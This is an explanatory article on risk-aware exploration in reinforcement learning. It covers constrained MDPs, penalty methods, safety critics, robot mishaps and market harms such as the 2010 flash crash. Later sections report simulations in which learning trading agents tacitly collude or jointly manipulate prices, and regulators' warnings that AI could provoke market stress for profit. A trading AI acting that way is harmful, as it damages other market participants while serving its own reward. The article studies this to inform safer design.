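# Risk-aware exploration in reinforcement learning: estimating the hazards of an action before taking it, in robotics and trading

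## Reinforcement learning, exploration and what counts as risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and financial trading.

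An agent starts with little information about what its actions will do, so it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In a simulator, a bad trial wastes a little computing time, but a physical robot can break its own arm or hit a bystander, and a trading program can lose real money. Risk-aware exploration methods estimate how dangerous an action is before the agent takes it, and use that estimate to decide whether to allow it.

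### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. For a robot arm, the state might hold the joint angles, the joint speeds and a camera image, and the action might be the motor torques. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, describes the equivalent for trading. The state holds market information and the agent's current holdings, and the action is a decision to buy, sell or hold, or a choice of order size. The reward, the number that scores each step, is typically a weighted sum that adds investment return and a term for complying with regulations, and subtracts trading costs and a term for risk. The designer picks the weights. Because risk is only one term in the sum, a large enough profit can outweigh any amount of it.

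Trading agents act by sending orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a given quantity. A market order executes immediately at the best available prices, whatever they are. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and waits if nobody will trade at that price yet. The order book is the list of waiting limit orders. A large market order can use up the best of these, which moves the price against the trader, an effect called price impact.

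The rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation is its policy. Learning means improving the policy, and the yardstick is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant harms. If an agent makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.95, its effective horizon is about two seconds, and a collision ten seconds away counts for roughly 0.6% of its full weight in the return.

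The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Reinforcement learning usually models the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent knew those probabilities and the problem were small enough, it could compute the best policy without trying any actions, but the probabilities are usually unknown.

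### How agents explore

An agent learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose a robot has two ways of gripping a cup. The first works 60% of the time, and the robot has used it often. The second works 90% of the time, but the robot tried it once and dropped the cup. The robot now estimates their success rates at 60% and 0%, and if it always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will keep using the worse grip forever.

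The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes one at random. With ε = 0.01 and ten decisions a second, the agent takes a random action about every ten seconds. Where actions are continuous, as with motor commands, programmers add random noise to each command instead. Novelty bonuses direct exploration toward unfamiliar states by giving the agent extra reward for reaching them. The bonus may shrink with the number of visits to a state, or it may equal the error of a model that predicts what comes next.

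None of these methods accounts for danger. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Novelty bonuses are largest where the agent has the least data, which is also where any risk estimate learned from the same data is least reliable. More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, points out that an agent that explores by following one coherent plan for a long stretch could do more harm than an agent making random moves. The next command may undo a random move, but an agent following a bad plan continues until the plan ends.

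### What an average hides

Ignorance is only part of the trouble. Give the agent every probability and it may still choose the hazardous action, because its objective is an average. Take an action that pays +1 with probability 0.999 and −500 with probability 0.001. Its average is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−500) = 0.499,

which beats a safe action worth 0.4. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the −500 stands for. If it is a sum of money that the owner can lose many times over and carry on, 0.499 is the better bargain. If it is a wrecked robot, there are no further trials to average over.

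García and Fernández reproduce a similar case from a 1994 paper by Heger. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst outcome of 44 + 2γ. Another has an expected return of 310 + 2γ and never returns less than that. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy, which gains it one point on average but could leave it 266 points below the second policy's minimum.

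Learning from samples makes this worse. After 500 tries of the +1/−500 action, the agent has about a 61% chance of never having seen the loss. In that case, it estimates the action's value at 1.0, twice the true figure, and can't detect the error from its data.

Small chances of harm also add up over many decisions. A robot that makes 10 decisions a second for 3 hours makes 108,000 decisions. If each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the robot will cause about 11 harmful events on average. If the decisions are independent, a 99% chance of causing no harm in those three hours requires the chance per decision to be about 1 in 11 million. A few thousand trial runs of single actions are too few to show that the chance is that low.

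### Violations, risk estimates and gates

Before estimating risk, designers have to decide which events are unacceptable, such as a collision or a breached capital limit. These events are called violations. A risk estimate is a number, computed before an action, that measures how likely or how severe a bad outcome would be. A gate is a rule that uses this estimate to allow, change or replace the proposed action. Suppose a robot's policy proposes moving towards a shelf at one metre a second, and the estimated chance of contact is 3%. A gate with a threshold of 1% might halve the speed or hand control to a more cautious policy.

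The estimate can take several forms. A safety critic is a learned function that predicts the discounted chance of a future violation, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. A gate that uses any of these estimates can still pass a harmful action, or block a harmless one that the agent needed to try in order to improve.

A risk estimate also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, so more data does not remove it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. If a walking robot has crossed the same wet floor ten thousand times and slipped on 1% of crossings, its uncertainty about the next crossing is aleatoric, and its designers can decide whether that risk is tolerable. A robot that has never walked on a wet floor may also estimate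 the risk at 1%, but its uncertainty is epistemic, so its designers should carefully gather more data before relying on the estimate.

García and Fernández made nearly the same distinction in 2015, calling the two kinds inherent and parameter uncertainty. Which kind dominates depends on the application. In *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control*, Yu and Rosendo (2021) argue that engineered systems are nearly deterministic, so most of the risk in robot control comes from missing information. For trading, Hoque and colleagues stress that market dynamics shift with regulation, technology and the behaviour of other traders. Old data therefore becomes less useful, and epistemic uncertainty that the agent had reduced can increase again.

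### Putting a limit on expected cost

The most common way to write safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, each step now produces a cost, for instance 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. The task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Profit can no longer buy off risk without end, since the cost has its own budget.

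The limit still applies to an average. If d is one collision per run, a policy that has one collision in every run meets it, and so does a policy that has a hundred collisions in one run out of a hundred. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing the constraint, ranging from this expected total to a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. An inequality connects the weaker forms to the stronger ones: the probability of at least one collision is never greater than the expected number of collisions. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of any collision at 1%, but a limit of 10 does not limit that chance at all.

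Suppose the designers accept an average. Does the agent at least stay within it while learning? Generally it does not, and the standard training methods show why. The penalty method, which researchers call the Lagrangian method, turns the constraint into a price λ and maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d). After each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

new λ = old λ + α × (measured cost − d),

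with λ kept at zero or above and α setting the step size. Say the limit is 10 collisions per run, the current policy has 40, and λ starts at 0. The collisions have to happen before the price moves at all. It then keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds 10, so by the time the policy complies the price is too high and the agent turns overcautious. Cost falls well below the limit, the price sinks, and the collisions return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, diagnosed these swings and damped them by making the price respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well (a PID controller, in engineering terms).

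In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an update, ADRC, that also estimates how the cost drifts as the policy changes and gradually tightens the limit from the agent's starting level. They measured how much of training each version spent over the limit on two simulated driving tasks, pushing a box and steering a racing car to a goal. PPO, TRPO and TD3 are standard training algorithms.

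| Algorithm and task | Plain penalty | PID penalty | ADRC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, box pushing | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, box pushing | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing car | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PPO and TRPO improved, though results varied considerably between runs, and TD3 barely improved on the racing car. Even in the best result in the table, the agent spent 29% of its training over the limit, which is too much for training on an expensive machine.

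Another approach is to constrain each policy update. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the best-known example, changes the policy in small steps, choosing each step so that the predicted cost of the new policy stays within the limit. The prediction comes from a finite sample of recent runs and holds only approximately, so the new policy can exceed the limit. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO or for the PPO and TRPO penalty methods, either during or after training.

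A comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) supports this, using safety costs recorded during training on a simulated car task. An agent with no constraint had a mean cost of 19.9, and in its worst 1% of cases the cost was at least 68. CPO lowered the mean to 16.8 but raised that worst-case threshold to 73, and the PID penalty lowered the mean to 13.7 but raised the threshold to 83. The paper's own method, which aims to keep every run within budget, had a mean of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero, so high costs were avoidable on this task.

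Averaging over the course of training hides violations too. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed that the known theoretical bounds for penalty-type methods let a cautious round cancel a dangerous one, and so guarantee safety only for the final policy. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, show that if the cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the budget, the running total of the differences stays tiny even though the agent is over budget in half of all rounds. Their algorithm chooses among ready-made controllers before each run and doesn't let earlier rounds under budget offset later overruns. It penalizes cost only when the estimated cost exceeds the budget, and then just enough to bring it back within budget. On a simulated quadrotor and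 a simulated building, this made the total excess 6 to 9 times lower than with earlier methods, but didn't eliminate it.

Some algorithms do guarantee zero safety violations, but only under certain conditions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs after an initial estimation phase is safe, though policies during that phase may be unsafe. Pandit and colleagues note that other methods stay within the limit in every round, but these need to know at least one safe action at the outset, and that knowledge has to come from a source other than the agent's own trial and error.

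### Two early framings

García and Fernández anticipated this difficulty in their classification of safe reinforcement learning, which they defined as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. One branch changes what the agent optimises, which can be the worst case, a blend of return and risk, or return under a constraint. The other keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk to guide the choice of action. Constrained Markov decision processes belong to the first branch, and most gates belong to the second.

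*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* started from the practice at the time of hard-coding agents to avoid known disasters. A helicopter controlled by reinforcement learning, for example, might have a fixed routine that overrides the policy and gains height whenever the ground is too close. This routine is a gate with a very simple risk estimate, and it works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. An agent running a power grid can fail in many more ways, and nobody is likely to list them all.

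The paper's suggested alternatives include learning from demonstrations and exploring in simulation. Several others apply to individual actions. The designers could let a quadcopter experiment freely far above the ground, where there is time to rescue it, or permit a dive only if a trusted policy could still pull out of it. The agent could also ask a person before doing anything doubtful. But no supervisor can review ten decisions a second, so the agent would have to pick out the few actions worth asking about, and for that it already needs a good risk estimate.

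## How exploratory actions cause damage in robots and markets

To decide which actions to ask about, an agent needs some idea of how trials go wrong. Robots do most of their damage through force and load, while trading programs do most of theirs through orders, and other people often bear part of the losses.

### Force, falls and wear

Many robot arms follow position commands. The program sets a target for the hand, and the motors push towards it, harder the further away the hand still is. The arm behaves much like a spring:

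force = stiffness × remaining distance.

At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a robot hand with a target 12 millimetres below a table top presses with 12 newtons, which is reasonable for wiping a stain. With a target 10 centimetres below, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack. An agent that misjudges the table's height, or explores by adding random noise to its targets, can make that mistake in one step.

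The damage from a collision depends largely on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. A 100-kilogram robot rolling at one metre a second carries 50 joules, and at half that speed only 12.5. Falls can be worse, since a 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules into its own joints, the floor and anything or anyone underneath.

People nearby are exposed to the same forces. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) warn in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a 1% error rate could be costly in a factory but deadly in a hospital.

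Random noise on motor commands makes the motors reverse direction many times a second, and each reversal loads the gears. The resulting wear on the joint is harder to catch because no single command counts as a violation, so a gate that checks actions one at a time would let them all through.

Other trials leave the robot intact but stuck. It may be lying on its back, or the object it was practising with may have rolled out of reach. Learning then stops until a person resets the scene. FARL, a training method for robot arms, treats failures that need human intervention as a separate class.

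### RAX: a rule after each mishap

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several mishaps during exploration on real robots. The paper's system, RAX, gives a language model an instruction, access to a robot's sensors and motor controls, and a limited number of attempts. As a coding agent, the model writes control code, runs it, examines the outcome and revises the code.

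RAX explores, but it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it trains no policy and keeps the language model's parameters fixed. Between attempts, it changes only its store of programs, notes and tested skills.

Two of the mishaps happened on the RB-Y1, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The agent planned a turn on the spot, and the rear of the base swung into a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked every base movement against the area the base would sweep. Later the robot squatted to lift a bucket, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the machine. A human operator supplied the remedy, which was to stand up before lifting, and the agent stored it as a rule.

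The third involved a Franka, a robot arm common in research laboratories. The agent chose an unusual posture that drove the arm's elbow into a camera. Afterwards it used only more natural postures, kept the arm away from the cameras and recalibrated the camera it had hit.

In all three cases, the rule came only after the harm. Penalty methods for constrained learning have the same weakness, but RAX needs very few mishaps. One bump against a cabinet produced a check that applies to every later turn, whereas a policy trained by trial and error would usually need many collisions before its behaviour changed reliably.

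The agent also applied the rules to new situations. When an operator placed a banana in front of the camera that the arm had hit earlier, the agent refused to pick it up and asked for it to be moved, because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. This gate used a sensible risk estimate, but the agent built it only after hitting the camera.

Learning hazards this way is tolerable when the first encounter does little damage, such as denting a cabinet while learning a rule about turning. None of the three mishaps involved a person, but if one had injured someone, a rule written afterward would have come too late for that person. Exploration also didn't always suggest the remedy, since the operator came up with the fix for the wrist.

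The two collisions were probably avoidable. Predicting whether a base or an elbow will hit something requires the robot's shape and a map of its surroundings, and RAX gives the agent depth sensing and access to models of the robot's geometry. The agent could have checked for collisions before the first turn. The load on the wrist was harder to predict because it depends on the bucket's weight as well as the robot's posture.

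On another task, a one-sentence warning was enough to make the agent cautious before any accident had happened. The agent had to insert pegs into a transparent board, and the instructions warned that the wrist camera measured depth poorly at close range. So it used the closed gripper as a probe, lowering it in steps of 1.5 millimetres until the force reading changed by 3 to 4 newtons. Small steps keep the force of an unexpected contact low. The board still shifted during attempts at the tightest holes, and the agent had to ask the operator to tape it down.

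### A trader's own losses

The most common harm from exploration in a market is the cost of trading. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, and the gap is called the spread. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second and picks a random action 1% of the time. In a 6.5-hour trading day, it takes about 2,340 random actions. If each is a market order for 100 shares and the spread is two cents, each order loses half the spread, or one cent, per share. That is one dollar per order and about $2,340 for the day, not counting any effect the orders have on the price.

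The positions the agent builds up can cost far more. An agent that borrows to hold shares worth ten times its capital loses all of that capital if the price falls 10%.

A trading program may also keep sending orders if it fails to register that earlier ones have gone through, as happened at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. This can happen in programs that don't learn, but an exploring agent adds to the danger because it sends unusual sequences of orders that nobody has tested.

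### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and wrote a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

According to the joint report, markets were already volatile when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's automated program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

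The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. Because it set its selling rate by trading volume, it created a feedback loop. Short-term traders bought its contracts and soon resold them, and each resale raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

Those traders could hold only a limited number of contracts. Using records from every account in the E-mini market, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level.

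The damage spread to people with no connection to the sale. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from retail customers. Some of them had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and those orders were triggered when few buyers were left.

Sources disagree about how much the selling program was to blame. In a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the seller, Waddell & Reed, said that its contracts were just 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. But the day's volume is a poor measure of the program's effect, because the program sold nearly half of its order in 13 minutes. The better defence is that the market was already fragile. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC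 commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the program caused damage.

The program followed a fixed rule and did not use reinforcement learning. The crash shows that an automated order that would be harmless on a calm day can exhaust the available buyers on a volatile one, spreading losses to people unconnected with the order. It doesn't show what a learning agent would have done. An agent rewarded for selling at good prices would have had an incentive to slow down as the price fell, while one rewarded only for finishing on schedule would not. Such days are rare, so either agent's training data would hardly have covered them.

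### Traders that learn to hold back

Learning agents can also harm a market without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which reinforcement-learning traders came to earn cartel-like profits without communicating.

A small example shows what they stood to gain. Suppose news makes an asset worth $12 more than its current price, and every unit bought pushes the price up by $1. Two traders know the news. If each maximises its own profit given what the other does, each buys 4 units. The price rises by $8, so each trader earns $4 a unit, or $16 in total. If both bought only 3 units, the price would rise by $6 and each would earn $18. But a trader who buys 4 while the other buys 3 earns $20 and leaves the other with $15, so each is tempted to buy the fourth unit.

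The standard view is that human traders need to communicate to resist that temptation. Dou and colleagues put two learning programs in the same position. In each period of the simulation there is a new asset, and both programs know its true value. Three other parties take part:

- a noise trader, who buys or sells at random;
- long-term investors, who respond to the price and ignore news;
- a market maker, who takes the other side of the trades and sets the price, using a rule that it keeps re-estimating from past data.

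Each program uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method. It keeps a table with one estimated value for every combination of situation and order size. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the present asset's value. After each trade the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation).

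The programs explore by the epsilon-greedy method, placing random orders with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Each order size is tried at random about 1.3 million times. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each market setting and continued each session until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

With little noise in the market, the programs earned about 10% more than competing traders would. Two traders acting as a perfect cartel could earn at most about 12.5% more, as in the example, where $18 replaces $16. The programs sustained these profits through a price-trigger strategy, in which both place small orders as long as the last price moved moderately. If it moved sharply, which suggests that somebody placed a large order, both place large orders for about two periods, and both earn less.

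The programs learn this rule on their own. Early on, large orders do well against an opponent acting at random. Once both programs favour large orders, the profits from them shrink. The programs then find through occasional exploration that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Small orders lead to further moderate moves, so the pattern sustains itself.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the price. The programs did not respond to a disturbance equal to 0.25% of their usual order, but responded to disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% with a burst of large orders of similar size each time. When they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero.

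With a lot of noise, the programs can't infer from the price what the other trader did, so this strategy can't work. They still ended up with small orders and high profits, but because of an error in learning. When the noise trader buys at the same moment as a program, the price jumps and the program loses money. The loss lowers the program's estimated value for large orders, so it stops placing them and never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky gain makes the estimate too high, but the program then repeats the order, and the later results correct it. The robot that dropped a cup on its only attempt with the better grip made the same error as the programs that stopped placing large orders.

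Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both programs stop placing them, and each profits from the other's smaller orders. Over-pruning also prevailed at every noise level when long-term investors were scarce. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period, the other did not retaliate.

Either way, other people in the market are worse off. In the small example, restraint leaves the price $6 short of the asset's true value instead of $4, so other traders learn less from the price. In the simulations, when the programs made higher profits, prices were less informative and liquidity was lower, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. A gate that estimates only the trader's own losses would not detect this harm, because small orders are safe for the agent that places them. It might even make over-pruning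 worse by blocking large trial orders.

### How far the simulations carry over

The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during trading hours, 20 million periods is more than three years and 50 billion is about 8,500 years. Yang (2025), who discussed the work at a finance workshop, asked whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, and whether a market stays the same for long enough.

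Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their programs in simulators before trading live, so the number of periods need not be a barrier. This answers only part of the objection, because the programs in the experiment learn together from the start, whereas real competitors train theirs separately. Programs trained separately might not restrain their trading when they first trade against each other.

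Newer algorithms may need far less time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 paper by Frick in which a more modern method reached above-competitive prices after much less training than Q-learning. That result is for firms pricing products, a setting with less noise than a financial market.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton researchers themselves say there was none. The objection is strongest for over-pruning, where the programs don't respond to each other at all. Other traders face the same worse prices whatever the behavior is called, but the distinction matters in law because US competition enforcers look for communication or shared intent.

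In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) defends using simulations to study trading programs by arguing that programs, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one reason they might behave differently in a real market, but the real market could still differ from the simulated one in ways that matter. Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the simulated results against real trading. Based on the simulations, learned collusion is a credible risk, but how common it is remains unknown.

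### Learned manipulation and official warnings

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes simulations of learning programs that plan ahead in markets with feedback traders, who buy because the price has been rising. When there were enough feedback traders, the programs found a more aggressive strategy. They bought together on good news, pushed the price above the asset's value, and sold to the feedback traders before it fell. They again coordinated without communicating. This strategy makes prices swing more widely, which is closer to the damage of 2010 than the less informative prices caused by the earlier kind of collusion.

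In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that AI models might "learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely (quoted in the news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*). The committee also warned that the models could facilitate collusion or other manipulation.

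In April 2026 the Bank of England told the UK Parliament that it was running simulations of the risks from AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's work on trading agents will focus on herding, in which many agents sell at once and deepen a fall. An agent's own risk estimate can easily miss this, because a sale that is safe for one agent acting alone may be dangerous if a hundred agents with similar training also sell in the same second. The Bank added in its letter that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" as firms deploy more advanced AI.

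Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, later said in a speech that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under strain, as Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported. In October 2026 Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, said that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). The Bank's warnings are about what learning traders could do, and rest more on reasoning and simulation than on incidents.

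### How the two kinds of harm differ

The time available to check an action differs between robots and trading agents. The first time RAX got a banana into an air fryer on the real Franka, the agent spent 72 minutes computing and the robot spent 3 minutes moving. At that pace, there is time for a slow risk estimate or a question to a person. Once the agent had turned its solution into a program, computing took 18 seconds for the whole task, so any check had to be built into the code. In the flash crash, the order book emptied in 13 minutes, and only an automatic safeguard was fast enough to help.

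Physical damage usually lasts until someone repairs it, but its extent is often easy to see. Market damage can seem to have reversed when it hasn't. The E-mini recovered within 36 minutes of the start of the sale, but this did not reduce the loss of a customer who had sold at 60% below the earlier price. That loss could be reversed only if an exchange cancelled the trade, as exchanges did for some of that day's trades.

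The losses also fall on different people. A robot's owner pays for most of what it breaks, and only people within its reach are at risk, so a fence or an empty room protects them. A trading firm pays for its own bad positions, but it cannot isolate other market participants from the effects of its trades. Retail customers in 300 other securities lost money in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, and a firm that counts only its own profit and loss has no reason to include such losses in its risk estimate.

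The two environments also respond differently to probing. RAX touched the table under the peg board at three points and found that it rose by about 3.4 millimetres for every 10 centimetres. The touching did not alter the slope, so the measurement stayed valid. In a market, a trial order moves the price, and other traders learn from the move. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, the market maker sets prices from the most recent 10,000 periods, which include the agents' own experiments. If an agent measures its price impact with a few small orders, the estimate may no longer hold once the agent starts to trade on it.

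## Predicting whether an action will lead to failure

An agent can learn from past failures which actions to avoid, but it has to look several steps ahead, because a failure often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulation of a gas turbine with this property. Burning more fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can raise the fuel level by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or keep it. Above a small minimum, the humming then follows the rule

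new humming = 2 × new fuel level × old humming.

The score for each step goes up with fuel and down with humming, and a score below −1 counts as damage. If the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 3, the score is 2.9, well above the limit. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from now on, the humming rises to 5.1, 8.2 and then 12.2, while the score drops to 1.9, 0 and then −3.6. No other sequence of actions avoids the damage. Hans and colleagues call such a state supercritical. A gate that checked only the current score would have allowed the action that led to this state.

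### How a safety critic works

A safety critic learns to predict delayed failures like this one. Each state the agent reaches gets a label c, which is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise. On a real robot, the label might come from a force sensor or from a person who marks failures.

The critic is usually a neural network. It takes the state s and a proposed action a, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, written Q_risk(s, a). Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit this equation as closely as possible:

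Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent will take there, E is the expected value, and γ_risk is a discount factor. If s is already a violation, the value is 1. Otherwise it is γ_risk times the average risk at the next step.

Take γ_risk = 0.9 and a robot arm that is about to push a cup to the edge of a table. The push is sure to get the cup there. The next action then has an even chance of knocking it off at the step after, and if the cup survives that, it is safe for good. The values, starting from the violation and working backwards, are

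- 1 once the cup has fallen;
- 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45 for the action at the edge;
- 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for the push that brings the cup to the edge.

A gate with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the push, while one with a threshold of 0.5 allows both the push and the next action, whose estimate is 0.45. The true chance that the push ends with a broken cup is 0.5, but the discount lowers the estimate.

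The agent does not know that the chance is one in two, so it has to learn this from recorded steps. For each record, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation, using the critic's current estimate for the next state, and moves the critic's output towards the result. At the edge of the table, half the records give a target of 0.9 and half give 0. The output with the smallest squared error is their mean, 0.45. Records of the earlier push then get a target of 0.405. In this way, the estimated risk spreads backwards from each violation to the actions that led to it.

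When the agent proposes an action, the gate compares the critic's value with the threshold. If the value is low enough, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the agent can resample by drawing another action from its policy, or hand control to a recovery policy, a separate policy that steers the system back to a safer state.

### Risk as the chance of reaching an error state

The equation comes from work on industrial plants. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), defined risk as the probability that a run ends in an error state, such as a tank overflowing. Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning had looked at the variance of the return or at its worst outcomes. Variance was a poor guide to error states in their tests, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance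 than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

They also objected to giving error states a large negative reward. A penalty does not tell the designer how likely an error is, and if an explosion could kill people, it seems wrong to combine it with the plant's yield in a single reward. So their algorithm learned risk and return separately. It began with the policy of least risk, then gave the return increasing weight until the risk in some state passed a limit.

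They tested it on a six-by-six grid with error states along two sides, where a move went astray 21% of the time. With the risk limit at 0.13, the policy that ignored risk broke the limit in two states and had an average value of 0.46. The least risky policy stayed within the limit everywhere, and its value was only slightly lower, at 0.442. However, the limit applied to the policy as a whole, and the learner ran into error states in simulated episodes during its search.

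Geibel and Wysotzki also showed that the discounted risk can never be higher than the true risk. They still discounted the risk in some experiments, because learning can oscillate when only the reward is discounted. To avoid understating the risk, they kept two estimates, using the discounted one for learning and checking the undiscounted one against the limit. The later safety critics in this section mostly keep only the discounted estimate.

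Hans and colleagues applied the check to individual actions. Their safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took an action and then switched to a backup policy. The agent starts in a safe state and explores outwards, trying only actions that pass. The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it cannot choose a safe action. On the simulated turbine, the agent explored much of the state space without damage, and the data were good enough to find the best possible policy. The turbine was much simpler than a robot with a camera, with only two state variables, three actions and no randomness.

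### Rejecting an action and drawing another

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks and more complicated robots with a method called SQRL. The agent first learns a policy and a safety critic on an easy task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to screen its actions. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks among the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. Training also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions.

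All the tests were in simulation. In one, an agent whose moves were partly random had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. It took the longer way with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. It fell about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres a second fell around 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. A five-fingered hand learning to turn a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, though an agent without the critic became better at turning it. These rates exclude failures during practice, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot.

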